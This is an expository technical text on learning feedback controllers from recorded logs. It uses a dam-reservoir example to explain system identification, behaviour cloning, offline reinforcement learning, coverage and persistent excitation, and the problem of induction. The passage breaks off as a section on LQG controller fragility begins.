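# Learning controllers from recorded data: unverifiable causes, rare events and the limits of induction

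## How a controller is learned from recorded data

A controller is a device, program or person that repeatedly measures a system and acts on it to keep its behaviour close to what somebody wants. Thermostats, autopilots and the crews who open and close dam gates are all controllers. Engineers have traditionally designed automatic controllers by writing equations for the system and deriving a rule of action from them. A learned controller's rule comes wholly or partly from a fit to records of how the system has behaved.

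Control engineers were fitting models to measurements, under the name of system identification, long before modern machine learning. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) say that current methods are new in their scale, flexibility and opacity, which make the results harder to verify. With any method, the recorded data are finite and show how the system behaved under decisions that somebody else made.

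### Plant, policy and closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a reservoir, a vehicle or a patient. The plant's condition at time $t$ is its state, $x(t)$: enough information about the present that, given all later inputs, one could work out everything the plant does next. At each step the controller chooses an action, $u(t)$. The plant also receives a disturbance, $w(t)$, which is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as weather or traffic. Together these fix the next state:

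$$x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))$$

The function $f$ is the plant's dynamics, and in a learning problem some or all of it is unknown.

A controller seldom has access to the whole state. Its instruments supply an observation, $y(t)$, which is usually a few noisy measurements that depend on the state. In *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, Bitmead (2025) treats the state itself as something of a fiction, arguing that it belongs to the engineer's simplified model and that nobody can measure it exactly in a real plant.

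A policy, also called a controller here, is a rule that maps the observations so far to the next action. Designers compare policies by an objective, which is the total cost or reward over time, and they often impose constraints, such as a water level that the reservoir must never exceed.

Once a policy is running, the plant and controller form a closed loop. Each action changes the state, which changes the next observation and therefore the next action. Engineers close the loop because feedback changes how the plant behaves. It can stabilise an unstable plant, reduce the effect of disturbances, and make performance less sensitive to variations in the plant.

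Recorded data means a finite log of observations and actions that exists before anyone builds the new controller. The behaviour policy is whatever person or machine chose the actions in that log. In industry it may be hard to identify. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of start-ups and product changes in process plants, treats it as an unknown that could be any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control.

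### A reservoir with thirty years of logs

Suppose that the operators of a dam have kept a daily log for 30 years, or about 11,000 rows. Each row gives the water level, the inflow from the river and the position of the gate. The level stands for the state, the gate position is the action, and the inflow is a disturbance. Most of the dynamics is bookkeeping:

$$s(t+1) = s(t) + q(t) - r(s(t), u(t))$$

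Here $s$ is the stored volume, which follows from the water level, $q$ is the inflow during the day, and $r$ is the release, which depends on the gate opening and the water level. Evaporation and seepage are small enough to leave out. Conservation of mass therefore gives part of $f$ without learning it from data, but not the exact shape of $r$ or tomorrow's inflow.

The operators had to guard against drought, which is best done with a full reservoir, and against floods, which require empty space. They relied partly on storm forecasts received by telephone, and opened the gate ahead of the storms they expected. Nobody wrote the forecasts down. A learned controller is now meant to replace these operators, and its designers have the three columns of the log to train it on.

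Operators of real dams often seem to act on forecasts that are missing from the recorded data. Turner, Xu and Voisin (2020), in *Inferred inflow forecast horizons guiding reservoir release decisions across the United States*, tested whether past releases tracked water that had not yet arrived. For each week of the year, they fitted the release to the water in store plus the inflow over the following weeks, tried horizons of up to 30 weeks, and kept the horizon that best explained the operators' releases. They used the actual later inflow in place of the forecasts, because the operators' forecasts are difficult to obtain. They detected foresight at 283 of 316 dams. They then used a statistical classifier to extrapolate, and estimated that about 80% of large US dams use medium- or long-range inflow forecasts for at least part of the year. Some of the foresight is probably knowledge of planned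 releases from dams upstream, so these figures don't measure the use of weather forecasts alone.

Recorded data can lack even the actions taken. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems for learning algorithms, includes daily records of level, demand and inflow for Lake Como in northern Italy from 1946 to 2010. Anyone who wants the operators' decisions has to reconstruct them from changes in the lake's level.

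### Fitting a model, then designing for it

One route from log to controller goes through an explicit model of the plant. Its input is a set of transitions: a state, the action taken there, and the state that followed. The learning step picks the model $\hat f$ that makes the average squared error of its one-step predictions as small as possible:

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \big\| x(t+1) - \hat f(x(t),u(t)) \big\|^2$$

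If $\hat f$ is linear, a computer can calculate the solution immediately from a formula, whereas if $\hat f$ is a neural network, a training algorithm searches for a good solution. For the reservoir, the designers would fit the release function and, separately, a description of how inflow varies with the season and recent flow.

The design step follows fitting. An optimiser looks for the policy that scores best on the objective when $\hat f$ takes the place of the real plant. A common form is model predictive control, where the controller computes the best sequence of actions over a planning horizon, applies only the first, and repeats the calculation when the next measurement comes in.

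The quality of such a controller depends on its model, and models take a lot of work to build. The control theorist Karl Åström called it the cardinal sin of the field to believe that the plant is given, and Bitmead takes him to mean that modelling is probably the hardest part of the job. Under favourable conditions, theory can at least show how much data a given accuracy requires. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) considers a stable plant with one unknown coefficient and independent Gaussian noise. The length of record needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

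A controller can also be learned without fitting a model. For a linear plant and noise-free data, Willems' fundamental lemma implies that every trajectory the plant can produce is a weighted combination of recorded stretches, provided the recorded actions were varied enough. The log can then replace $\hat f$. Schoellig and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle crossing flat ground. With 51 data points, the theoretical minimum, the controller performed as well as one that had the exact model, and more data did not improve it. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, it needed more data and some error remained.

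Designers may train a separate predictive model when the recorded decisions are poor examples to copy. *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) describes two neural networks for flood control. The first learns from historical data to predict the water levels that follow from a given schedule of gates and pumps. The second is trained to propose schedules for which the first predicts little flooding and little wasted water. Training a single network to reproduce past schedules would have been simpler, but many of those schedules had ended in floods.

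### Imitating the recorded actions

Where the past decisions were good, copying them is the direct way. The usual method, behaviour cloning, takes pairs of observation and action and adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ until the recorded actions become as probable as possible under it. In symbols, it minimises the average of

$$-\log \pi_\theta(u(t) \mid y(t))$$

over the log, where $y(t)$ may include earlier observations too. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of fit that labels photographs. It needs no model of the plant and no objective, which is an advantage when the aim is hard to put into numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

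For the reservoir, cloning means predicting the gate position from the level, the inflow and the time of year. Hydrologists already fit such rules, mostly to represent dams in larger river models. For each week of the year, Turner and colleagues used a line with a single bend. The line is nearly flat when water is short and steeper above the bend, where operators release the excess. *Inferring and Simulating Forecast Use in Reservoir Control Policies* describes a similar exercise at 314 US reservoirs, using more flexible functions tuned by an evolutionary search.

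Cloning imitates the behaviour policy and does not try to improve on it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the method assumes an expert produced the data. A further difficulty at the reservoir is that the experts acted on telephone calls that the clone never receives.

### Estimating the long-run value of actions

Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better than the operators without first building a model of the water. Its input is again a set of transitions, each now with a reward, a score that the designer attaches to what happened at that step. Salaorni and colleagues score their simulated dam on meeting the day's demand, avoiding overflow and avoiding shortage. What the method estimates is the action value of a policy $\pi$:

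$$Q_\pi(x,u) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(t+k)\ \Big|\ x(t)=x,\ u(t)=u\Big]$$

In this formula, $r(t+k)$ is the reward $k$ steps later ($r$ no longer denotes the release), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $Q_\pi(x,u)$ is the expected total of these discounted rewards after taking action $u$ in state $x$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If we knew these values for the best possible policy, we would only need to take the action with the highest value in each state.

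The value of today's action should equal today's reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action available tomorrow. Many algorithms adjust their estimate of $Q$ until this holds, as nearly as possible, for every transition in the log. Later outcomes therefore affect the values of earlier actions. For example, opening the gate on Monday loses some stored water, but the action gains value because the empty space absorbs a flood on Thursday.

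The log need not come from an expert, because the rewards separate good outcomes from bad ones. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) lists a chemical plant's operating history and records of past production batches among the possible sources. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the cooling of a working data centre. They saved 14 to 21% of the cooling system's energy over 2,000 hours of experiments and broke no safety or operating constraint. A data centre's operators can run trials and step in if needed, but nobody would allow such trials on a river in flood.

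Offline reinforcement learning is hard because the learner must evaluate actions that the operators did not take, and it cannot check its estimates by trying those actions the way an ordinary reinforcement learner does. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the whole problem as answering "what if" questions from a fixed log.

### Why control differs from prediction

A controller's actions change the states that follow, so a new policy produces data of a different kind from the data that trained it. A forecast of tomorrow's inflow, by contrast, does not affect the river, even if it is badly wrong. Bitmead's central point about the field is that engineers collect data in one operating environment and use them in another, and that creating this difference is the whole purpose of installing a new controller.

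He illustrates it with a sugar mill in Queensland. The existing controllers reacted too slowly when the variety of cane changed, and engineers wanted a faster one. They added test signals to the running mill, fitted a model to the results and designed a new controller from it, but the controller performed disappointingly. They compared the mill's behaviour with the design's predictions and found that the model was accurate only for slow variations, the range in which the old controllers had worked. A second controller designed from the same model also failed its trial, but the data recorded while it was running contained more information about fast variations. The engineers then dropped the older data sets and fitted a model to a new experiment, which led to a controller that was accepted at the mill.

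Bitmead's counterexample is a camera-based sensor that estimates the speed and texture of froth in tanks for separating ore. Its makers trained it on large amounts of data, without a physical model, and it works reliably. He points out that the process is statistically steady, so future images resemble past ones, and that the learned part is not involved in choosing the control action.

Prediction and control overlap somewhat, because a forecast can change what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies such forecasts, such as traffic predictions that lead drivers to change their route. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. In similar notation, the reservoir's log is a sample from $\mathcal{D}(\text{operators})$, while the learned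 controller has to perform well under $\mathcal{D}(\text{learned controller})$. Changing the distribution is a side effect of a traffic forecast but the intended result of a controller.

A good score on the log is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work well once it controls the gates. Designers might train a cloned policy on the first twenty years of the reservoir's record and find that it predicts the gate positions in the last ten very well. But those ten years came from the same operators, so they don't test the policy on the conditions its own decisions would create. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error on the expert's data from the error along the trajectories that the learned policy produces for this reason. Similarly, a new policy that stores more water for the summer will leave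 the reservoir fuller when autumn storms arrive than the operators usually allowed. The log has few days like that, so a model's good fit to the rest of the log is weak evidence about them.

### Four questions about the reservoir

Whichever route the designers choose, they will need assumptions that the log cannot supply, and before handing over the gate they face four questions.

1. What does the log cover? It spans thirty years of weather, but only those combinations of level and gate position that the operators brought about. The new policy will produce others.

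2. What caused what? In the log, a wide-open gate often comes a day or two before a high inflow. The designers need to know what the level would have done on those same days with the gate shut, and no row of the log records that.

3. What remains uncertain? Imagine a log of three hundred years instead of thirty, with the same three columns. Some doubts about the result of opening the gate would shrink, and perhaps others would stay where they were.

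4. What happens in a flood larger than any on record? Turner and colleagues remark that twenty years of data from one reservoir contain perhaps one or two flood or drought years, so thirty years may contain two or three. When a larger flood arrives, the controller will still set the gate somewhere, by a rule fitted to smaller ones.

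## Why learning from a finite record needs assumptions

All four questions concern days that are not in the log, so the designers have to reason from recorded days to unrecorded ones. This is inductive reasoning. Bitmead defines induction as inferring a general conclusion from particular instances, and counts fitting a model to data as an example. In a deductive inference, by contrast, the conclusion follows necessarily from the premises. If water is conserved and more flows into the reservoir than out, the stored volume must rise.

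The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that induction is weaker than deduction in two ways. An inductive conclusion can be false even when its premises are true, and adding another true premise can undermine an inference that was sound without it. For example, thirty years without a spill are a good reason to expect none next year, but not if a dam upstream has just failed.

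Control theory is deductive. Its theorems give guarantees about a controller if the system it controls meets certain assumptions, but no theorem can establish that a particular dam meets them.

### Hume's argument

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, divided the objects of reasoning into relations of ideas, such as Pythagoras's theorem, and matters of fact. His case against induction builds on that division:

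1. Any inference from recorded cases to an unrecorded one assumes that the unrecorded case will resemble them. This assumption is known as the uniformity principle.
2. A justification of the principle would have to come either from logic alone or from experience.
3. Logic cannot provide it, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change".
4. Experience cannot provide it either. The future has resembled the past so far, but that is evidence about tomorrow only for someone who already accepts the principle.
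5. So nothing justifies the principle, or any inference that depends on it.

Hume concluded that inferences from observed to unobserved cases rest on something other than proof. He did not predict that they would fail, and he thought people would go on making them out of habit.

The same gap appears in the standard test of a learned model, which fits the model to one part of the record and measures its accuracy on the rest. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky distinguish two inductive steps in this test. The model generalises from the training data, and then a person predicts that conditions in use will resemble those in the test data. They argue that nobody can show the second step to be reliable without circular reasoning.

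### No free lunch on three inputs

David Wolpert proved a mathematical relative of Hume's conclusion in 1996, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A toy case contains the main idea. Suppose that the reservoir has only three possible levels, and that the designers want to know whether a standard storm makes it spill if the gate stays shut. Write 1 for a spill and 0 for none. A full answer assigns a value to each level, and there are eight possible answers:

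| Function | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the log contains one storm at the low level, without a spill, and one at the middle level, with a spill. Only f3 and f4 fit this log, and they give different results for the high level. Any other pair of results would also leave two functions that differ there. Any rule for predicting the third value will therefore be right for one function in each pair and wrong for the other. If all eight functions are weighted equally, every rule is right half the time on average, the same as a coin flip.

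Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite set of inputs. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $f$ the true function, and $\text{err}$ the fraction of wrong answers on inputs outside the training data. Then

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}\big[\text{err}(A)\mid f\big]$$

has the same value for every $A$, when the sum runs over all possible functions.

To do better than a coin toss, a method needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some functions over others before any data arrive. For the reservoir, an obvious one is the assumption that extra water never prevents a spill, which rules out f3, f5, f6 and f7. Only f4 then fits the two recorded storms, so the designers can conclude that the reservoir would also spill from the high level. But if neither storm had caused a spill, both f1 and f2 would have fitted the record, and the same assumption would not have been enough to predict what happens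 at the high level.

Balduzzi, in *Falsifiable =⇒ Learnable*, measures how much a bias excludes. For $n$ distinct inputs with yes-or-no results, there are $2^n$ possible patterns. If a class of functions can fit all of them, his theorem gives no guarantee about new cases, however well the class fits the old ones. With 20 levels instead of three, the rule about extra water allows only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns, so a good fit would be hard to attribute to luck. But Balduzzi's guarantee only limits how much worse a learner does than the best function in its class, and in a badly chosen class even the best function may predict poorly.

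### What a finite-sample guarantee proves

Once the assumptions are in place, statisticians can calculate how far a finite sample is likely to mislead. Suppose that the designers have a model of tomorrow's water level, and call it wrong on any day when it misses by more than 5 cm. Let $p$ be its true error rate, and $\hat p$ its error rate in a test on $n$ days that played no part in fitting it. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits the probability of a large gap between them:

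$$P\big(|\hat p - p| > \alpha\big) \le 2e^{-2n\alpha^2}$$

For 1,000 test days and a gap of $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $2e^{-5}$, or about 0.013. If the model is wrong on 40 days, the designers can therefore report that its true error rate is at most 9%, using a method whose bound is wrong no more than about 1.3% of the time. They don't need to know anything about $p$ beforehand.

The 1.3% describes the method and does not apply to the single result. Campi (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning Under Consistency*, explains this with an urn from which someone draws 1,000 balls and finds that 72% are red. A person who already knows that the true share is 70% will think the estimate is good, while a person who knows that it is 50% will conclude that the sample was very unusual. Without some prior belief about the urn, nobody can say how likely it is that this particular estimate is close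 to the true share. Campi credits his colleague Simone Garatti with the observation that the guarantee suits a seller, who cares about the quality of the whole production, better than a buyer, who cares about one item. Like the buyer, the owner of a dam cares about a single result.

Hoeffding's inequality also needs three conditions if it is to say anything about the model in use:

1. The test days are independent of one another.
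2. They all come from one fixed distribution.
3. The days on which the model will be used come from that distribution too.

The days in the reservoir's log are not independent, even before anyone changes the controller. Wet days follow wet days, and each day's level depends on the level the day before, so 1,000 consecutive days usually contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Theorists can allow for this by making other assumptions. Tsiamis and colleagues review guarantees for a single unbroken run of data from a linear plant. In the basic case, the plant must not be explosively unstable, the noise must be independent and Gaussian, and the experimenter must choose the inputs at random. The reservoir's log does not meet the last condition, because the operators did not set the gate at random. When the conditions hold, the designer picks an accuracy and a tolerable probability of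 failure, and the theorem gives a length of record that is enough for every plant in the stated class.

It is doubtful that the distribution stays fixed over thirty years, since the climate or the operators' habits may shift. Campi points out that a system can obey unchanging laws and still appear to change to someone who records only part of it. Unlogged silt would have this effect in a reservoir, because as it builds up, the same water level corresponds to less water. A controller that keeps learning after installation adds to the problem, because the rule that chooses its actions also changes.

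A new controller's decisions make the days on which the model is used differ from those on which it was tested. Suppose that the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary days and 31% of days when the reservoir is nearly full, and that the operators let it get nearly full on one day in ten. The overall error rate is then $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 31\% = 4\%$, as in the test. If a new controller saves water for the summer and keeps the reservoir nearly full half the time, the error rate rises to 16%, even though the river and the dam are unchanged. The 9% ceiling was correct for the operators' days, but it does not apply to the new controller, and testing on ten times as many of those days would only have made the estimate for the operators' policy more precise.

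### When the data are enough on their own

Bitmead reserves the term "data-driven" for methods that use only the data and ignore how they were produced. He advises relying on such methods only when engineers know beforehand that the data are representative and will remain so. He thinks this condition often fails, especially in feedback control.

The froth sensor described earlier is his example of success. It works partly because conditions are steady and partly because the plant tolerates errors in the estimates, since a large ore plant can have 100 or more flotation cells working side by side and in sequence, each making a small improvement. The reported $R^2$, the share of variation that the estimates account for, never exceeds 0.9, but that is good enough for recovering ore, where nobody's safety depends on the estimates.

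Modelling the Queensland sugar mill required designed experiments. The test signals had to be as large as 30% of the full range of the mill's speed control, because variation in the cane otherwise hid the effect of the controls. In the mill, cane drops down a chute and passes an adjustable flap on its way to the rollers. The old controller closed the flap when the torque on the rollers rose too high, based on a long-standing belief that less cane would mean less torque. But model after model fitted to the experiments showed that the flap had practically no effect on torque.

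The mill's engineers were still not convinced, so the team ran a simpler test. The team switched off the feedback, moved the flap by one step and watched for about eight minutes. The torque did not change noticeably, while the chute steadily filled. The old controller had still worked adequately for years because, when the chute got too full, one of its two loops sped up the rollers. This lowered the torque, which made the other loop open the flap, the right correction but a late one. Years of acceptable operation were therefore poor evidence for the theory behind the design.

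### How far the replies to scepticism carry over

The no-free-lunch theorem weights all functions equally, but nobody considers them equally likely. Under equal weights, every unrecorded result is a coin toss unrelated to the log, so the theorem averages over worlds most of which contain nothing to learn. In the actual world, similar conditions usually have similar results, and methods that assume this often predict well, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning in general. This regularity helps less in control, because more than one plausible function can still fit the log. After two storms without a spill, f1 and f2 both describe ordinary reservoirs, and anyone who plans to keep the water high has to know which one is real.

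Physics can narrow the choice much further. Bitmead describes a motor in a small self-balancing robot. Electromagnetic theory implies that, under normal operating conditions, the motor's response has a known linear form with only two unknown numbers, so testing two frequencies is in principle enough to find them. The engineers tested sixty frequencies, fitted the model, and designed a controller that worked. Such an assumption does carry over to a new controller, because the two numbers are properties of the motor and don't depend on which controller sets the voltage, as long as the motor stays in the range where the linear form holds.

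Conservation of mass has the same advantage for the reservoir, but it supplies only part of the dynamics. The sugar mill had no adequate physical model to start from. Physical laws are themselves products of induction, as Hume could point out, but the evidence for them is far more varied than one dam's log.

Campi replies that if we assume the observations are independent and share a distribution, rigorous guarantees follow for any finite number of them, even when the distribution is unknown. His theory covers rules that keep a decision when new observations agree with it and change the decision when one does not. The complexity of a decision is the smallest number of observations that would have led to it on their own. In one example, he draws the tightest convex boundary around 500 randomly sampled homes. Seven homes form the corners that determine its shape, so the complexity is 7. It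 then follows from the theorem that at most 7.05% of the population lies outside the boundary. Bounds computed this way fail for at most one sample in ten million.

When the complexity can never exceed $d$, the probability that the next observation contradicts the decision, averaged over possible records, is at most $d/(n+1)$. Suppose the reservoir's designers always keep enough empty space for the largest yearly flood on record. One flood determines that choice, so $d = 1$, and with 30 years of data the chance that next year's flood is larger is at most 1/31, or about 3%, which is a high yearly risk for a large dam. This bound still holds if the controller changes, because the gate doesn't affect the floods coming from upstream. If the designers had instead used the highest water level of each year, the bound would apply only to the old operators' policy.

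The theory also does not cover least squares, the usual way to fit a model of a plant, because any new observation shifts the least-squares answer a little. Campi himself says that nobody can tell how a method will work in practice without a model of how the world reacts to our actions. For a learned controller, the designers are often trying to get that model from the log.

Spelda and Stritecky prefer a reply by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who looks for an optimal method instead of trying to prove one reliable. His strategy averages the predictions of $m$ candidate methods, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. After $n$ rounds, its success rate is at most $1.78\sqrt{\ln m / n}$ below that of the best candidate, whatever happens. With five methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 7 percentage points. This works for forecasts of the inflow, since one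 can score all five against the actual inflow every day. But only one controller at a time can operate the gate, and nobody observes what the other four would have done to the reservoir. Even a strategy that matched the best of the five would fail in a flood that none of them could handle.

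## Actions and states the record does not cover

A new controller produces a different mix of days than the log contains, which is why the water-level model's error rate could rise from 4% to 16%. Offline reinforcement learning theorists measure this mismatch with a ratio.

### Coverage and sample size

Let $d^D(x,u)$ be the probability that a row of the log has state $x$ and action $u$. Let $d^\pi(x,u)$ be the share of time that the new policy $\pi$ would spend in that state taking that action, with later steps counting for less if the objective discounts them. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two:

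$$C_\pi = \max_{x,u} \frac{d^\pi(x,u)}{d^D(x,u)}$$

A value of 1 means the new policy produces the same mix as the log, and larger values mean worse coverage. If the new policy produces a pair the log can never contain, $C_\pi$ is infinite.

If we sort days only by whether the reservoir was nearly full, the largest ratio is $C_\pi = 0.5/0.1 = 5$, because that was true of half of the new controller's days and a tenth of the operators'. The average error under the new policy can be at most $C_\pi$ times the average error on the log, so the limit here is 20%. The actual error is 16%.

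The number of rows, $n$, is a separate quantity. For one method of estimating the value of a policy, Jiang and Xie derive an error of at most a constant times

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The bound requires a condition on the candidate functions called completeness, explained below. Coverage and sample size enter only through $C_\pi/n$, so a coefficient of 5 means that the designers need five times as many rows for the same accuracy. A similar product appears when the number of states is finite. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the data needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grow as $|\mathcal S|H^2C^*/\epsilon^2$, where $|\mathcal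 S|$ is the number of states, $H$ is the number of steps, and $C^*$ is the coefficient of the best policy.

Recording the same operators for 300 years instead of 30 would multiply $n$ by ten but would not change $C_\pi$. If the operators always opened the gate when the reservoir was nearly full, and the new policy would keep it shut, $C_\pi$ is infinite and the bound is useless for any $n$. Steier (2025) concludes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

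The designers also can't calculate $C_\pi$ from the log alone. They know which gate position their policy would choose at each level, but how often each level would occur under that policy depends on the dynamics, which they are still trying to learn.

### Persistent excitation

Requiring a ratio for every pair of state and action is demanding when a plant's measurements are continuous, because the same pair hardly ever occurs twice. Control engineers often assume that the plant is linear, so that the responses to a few different combinations of state and action determine the responses to all the others. The recorded states and actions then only have to vary in enough directions, a property called persistent excitation.

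For a single input recorded over $T$ steps, take every stretch of $k$ consecutive actions and write the stretches side by side as columns. For $k=2$ this gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} u(0) & u(1) & \cdots & u(T-2)\\ u(1) & u(2) & \cdots & u(T-1)\end{bmatrix}$$

The input is persistently exciting of order $k$ if this matrix has full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. A gate that never moves does not meet this condition at order 2, because the matrix then has two identical rows.

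Willems' fundamental lemma, which lets an engineer use a log in place of a model, requires the recorded input to be persistently exciting of order $n+L$, where $n$ is now the number of state variables and $L$ is the length of the trajectories to be reproduced. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, proved the converse. For any input that falls short of this order, they construct a plant and a starting state for which the record leaves part of the plant's behaviour undetermined. This happens even though the plant is controllable, meaning that suitable actions could steer it to any state. A particular plant may need less variation, but an engineer who doesn't yet know the plant cannot count on that.

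With noisy data, the degree of excitation matters as well. Tsiamis and colleagues measure it with the matrix

$$V_T = z(0)\,z(0)^\top + z(1)\,z(1)^\top + \cdots + z(T-1)\,z(T-1)^\top$$

where $z(t)$ is a single column that lists the state and the action at step $t$. They call the data persistently exciting if the smallest eigenvalue of $V_T$ grows without limit as $T$ grows. That eigenvalue belongs to the combination of state and action that varies least in the log, where the error of a least-squares fit can be largest. Independent random inputs make it grow steadily. A controller that always reacts to the state in the same way can hold it at zero forever.

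### One log, two incompatible plants

Take a plant with one state and one action,

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t),$$

and suppose that the behaviour policy was always $u = -0.7x$. Substituting this into the equation gives $x(t+1) = (a - 0.7b)\,x(t)$. If the logged states are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the state halves at every step, and the designers learn that

$$a - 0.7b = 0.5.$$

The log gives no other information about $a$ and $b$. A plant with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$ reproduces it exactly, but so does one with $a = -0.2$ and $b = -1$, where the action pushes the state in the opposite direction. A longer log would not distinguish the two.

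Now suppose the designers want a faster response and install $u = -1.5x$. In the plant with $b=1$, the state is multiplied by $1.2 - 1.5 = -0.3$ at each step and decays quickly. In the plant with $b=-1$, the factor is $-0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3$, so the loop is unstable and a deviation grows to almost 14 times its original size in ten steps.

For a general controller $u=-kx$, every plant that fits the log gives the factor

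$$a - kb = 0.5 + (0.7-k)\,b.$$

The unknown $b$ drops out at the operators' own setting, $k = 0.7$, so it cannot be estimated from the log. Its effect grows in proportion to the distance of the new setting from 0.7.

Random disturbances to the plant would not resolve this either, because they would change $x$ but leave $u$ exactly $-0.7$ times $x$. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives the general test for noise-free data. The matrix that stacks the recorded states and actions must have rank equal to the number of state variables plus the number of inputs. Here the rank is 1, and it would have to be 2.

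Small random variations in the action remove the ambiguity. If the operators had used $u = -0.7x + e$, with $e$ drawn independently at each step, the plant would have followed

$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + b\,e(t).$$

Without disturbances, a single variation is enough to tell whether $b$ is $1$ or $-1$. At $x=8$ with $e = 0.1$, the next state is 4.1 if $b = 1$ and 3.9 if $b = -1$. With disturbances of standard deviation $\sigma_w$ and variations of standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the standard error of the estimated $b$ is about $\sigma_w/(\sigma_e\sqrt{T})$. For $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.1$, the standard error after 2,500 steps is 0.2, small enough to distinguish $1$ from $-1$ easily. Doubling $\sigma_e$ would cut the number of steps needed to a quarter. The calculation fails if the variations are related to the disturbances, for example if operators adjusted the gate in response to a forecast.

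The original log is still enough to design a stabilising controller. Van Waarde and colleagues consider all the plants that fit the data and ask whether one controller would work for every one of them. They show that data can be sufficient for stabilising a plant without being sufficient for identifying it. In this example, the controller $u=-0.7x$ stabilises every plant that fits the log. No other value of $k$ does, because for any other value some $b$ makes the loop unstable. They also prove that finding the controller with the lowest quadratic cost requires data with essentially as much information as identification needs.

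### When the features are covered but the states are not

Most reinforcement learning uses a weaker assumption than a linear plant. The designer picks $d$ features, which are numbers computed from the state and action, and assumes that action values are weighted sums of them. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) studied the favourable case where the value of every policy is exactly linear in the features and the log varies as evenly as possible across all $d$ directions. Ordinary least squares then works well in a problem with one step. They proved that over $H$ steps, any method needs a number of rows that grows at least as fast as $(d/2)^H$ to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error.

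Their proof constructs a plant with $H$ stages. Each stage has $d/2$ ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one special state, which it never contains. The argument then has four steps:

1. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for one of the two actions, divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Because values are linear in the features, the special state must be worth $\sqrt{d/2}$ times as much as that action in an ordinary state.
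2. That same action leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next stage. Working backwards from the end, each stage therefore multiplies the value by $\sqrt{d/2}$ again.
3. All logged rewards are zero until the last stage, where they are $+1$ or $-1$. Their average is either exactly 0 or $(d/2)^{-H/2}$.
4. A policy that starts in the special state is worth 0 if the average is 0, and 1 otherwise. The learner can tell which only by detecting the tiny average in the noisy rewards of the last stage.

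With 20 features and 10 stages, the average to be detected is 0.00001, and detecting it takes on the order of 10 billion rows. One more stage raises that to 100 billion. Even when a method's estimates are right on average, their error grows geometrically as the method works back through the stages.

$C_\pi$ is infinite here because the policy visits states that the log never contains. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that even a finite $C_\pi$ does not permit efficient learning in general, even if the true value function is among the candidates.

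Two kinds of extra assumption restore a guarantee. The first is that the new policy stays close to the log at every stage, so that the product of the amplification factors is small. The second is completeness, which requires that if we take any candidate function as the value of tomorrow's state and compute today's value from it, the result is also a candidate. Jiang and Xie point out that adding candidate functions can break this condition, so a larger neural network is not a reliable remedy.

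The proof rules out a general guarantee from assumptions that are sufficient for ordinary prediction. Its plant is artificial, however, so the proof does not imply that a real reservoir would need billions of rows.

### When small errors in the model are expensive

Even if the log excites every direction, the remaining errors may matter a great deal. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a classic control problem, the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem. The plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, the cost is quadratic in the state and the action, and the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. Engineers who know the plant can calculate the best controller, called the LQG controller, exactly.

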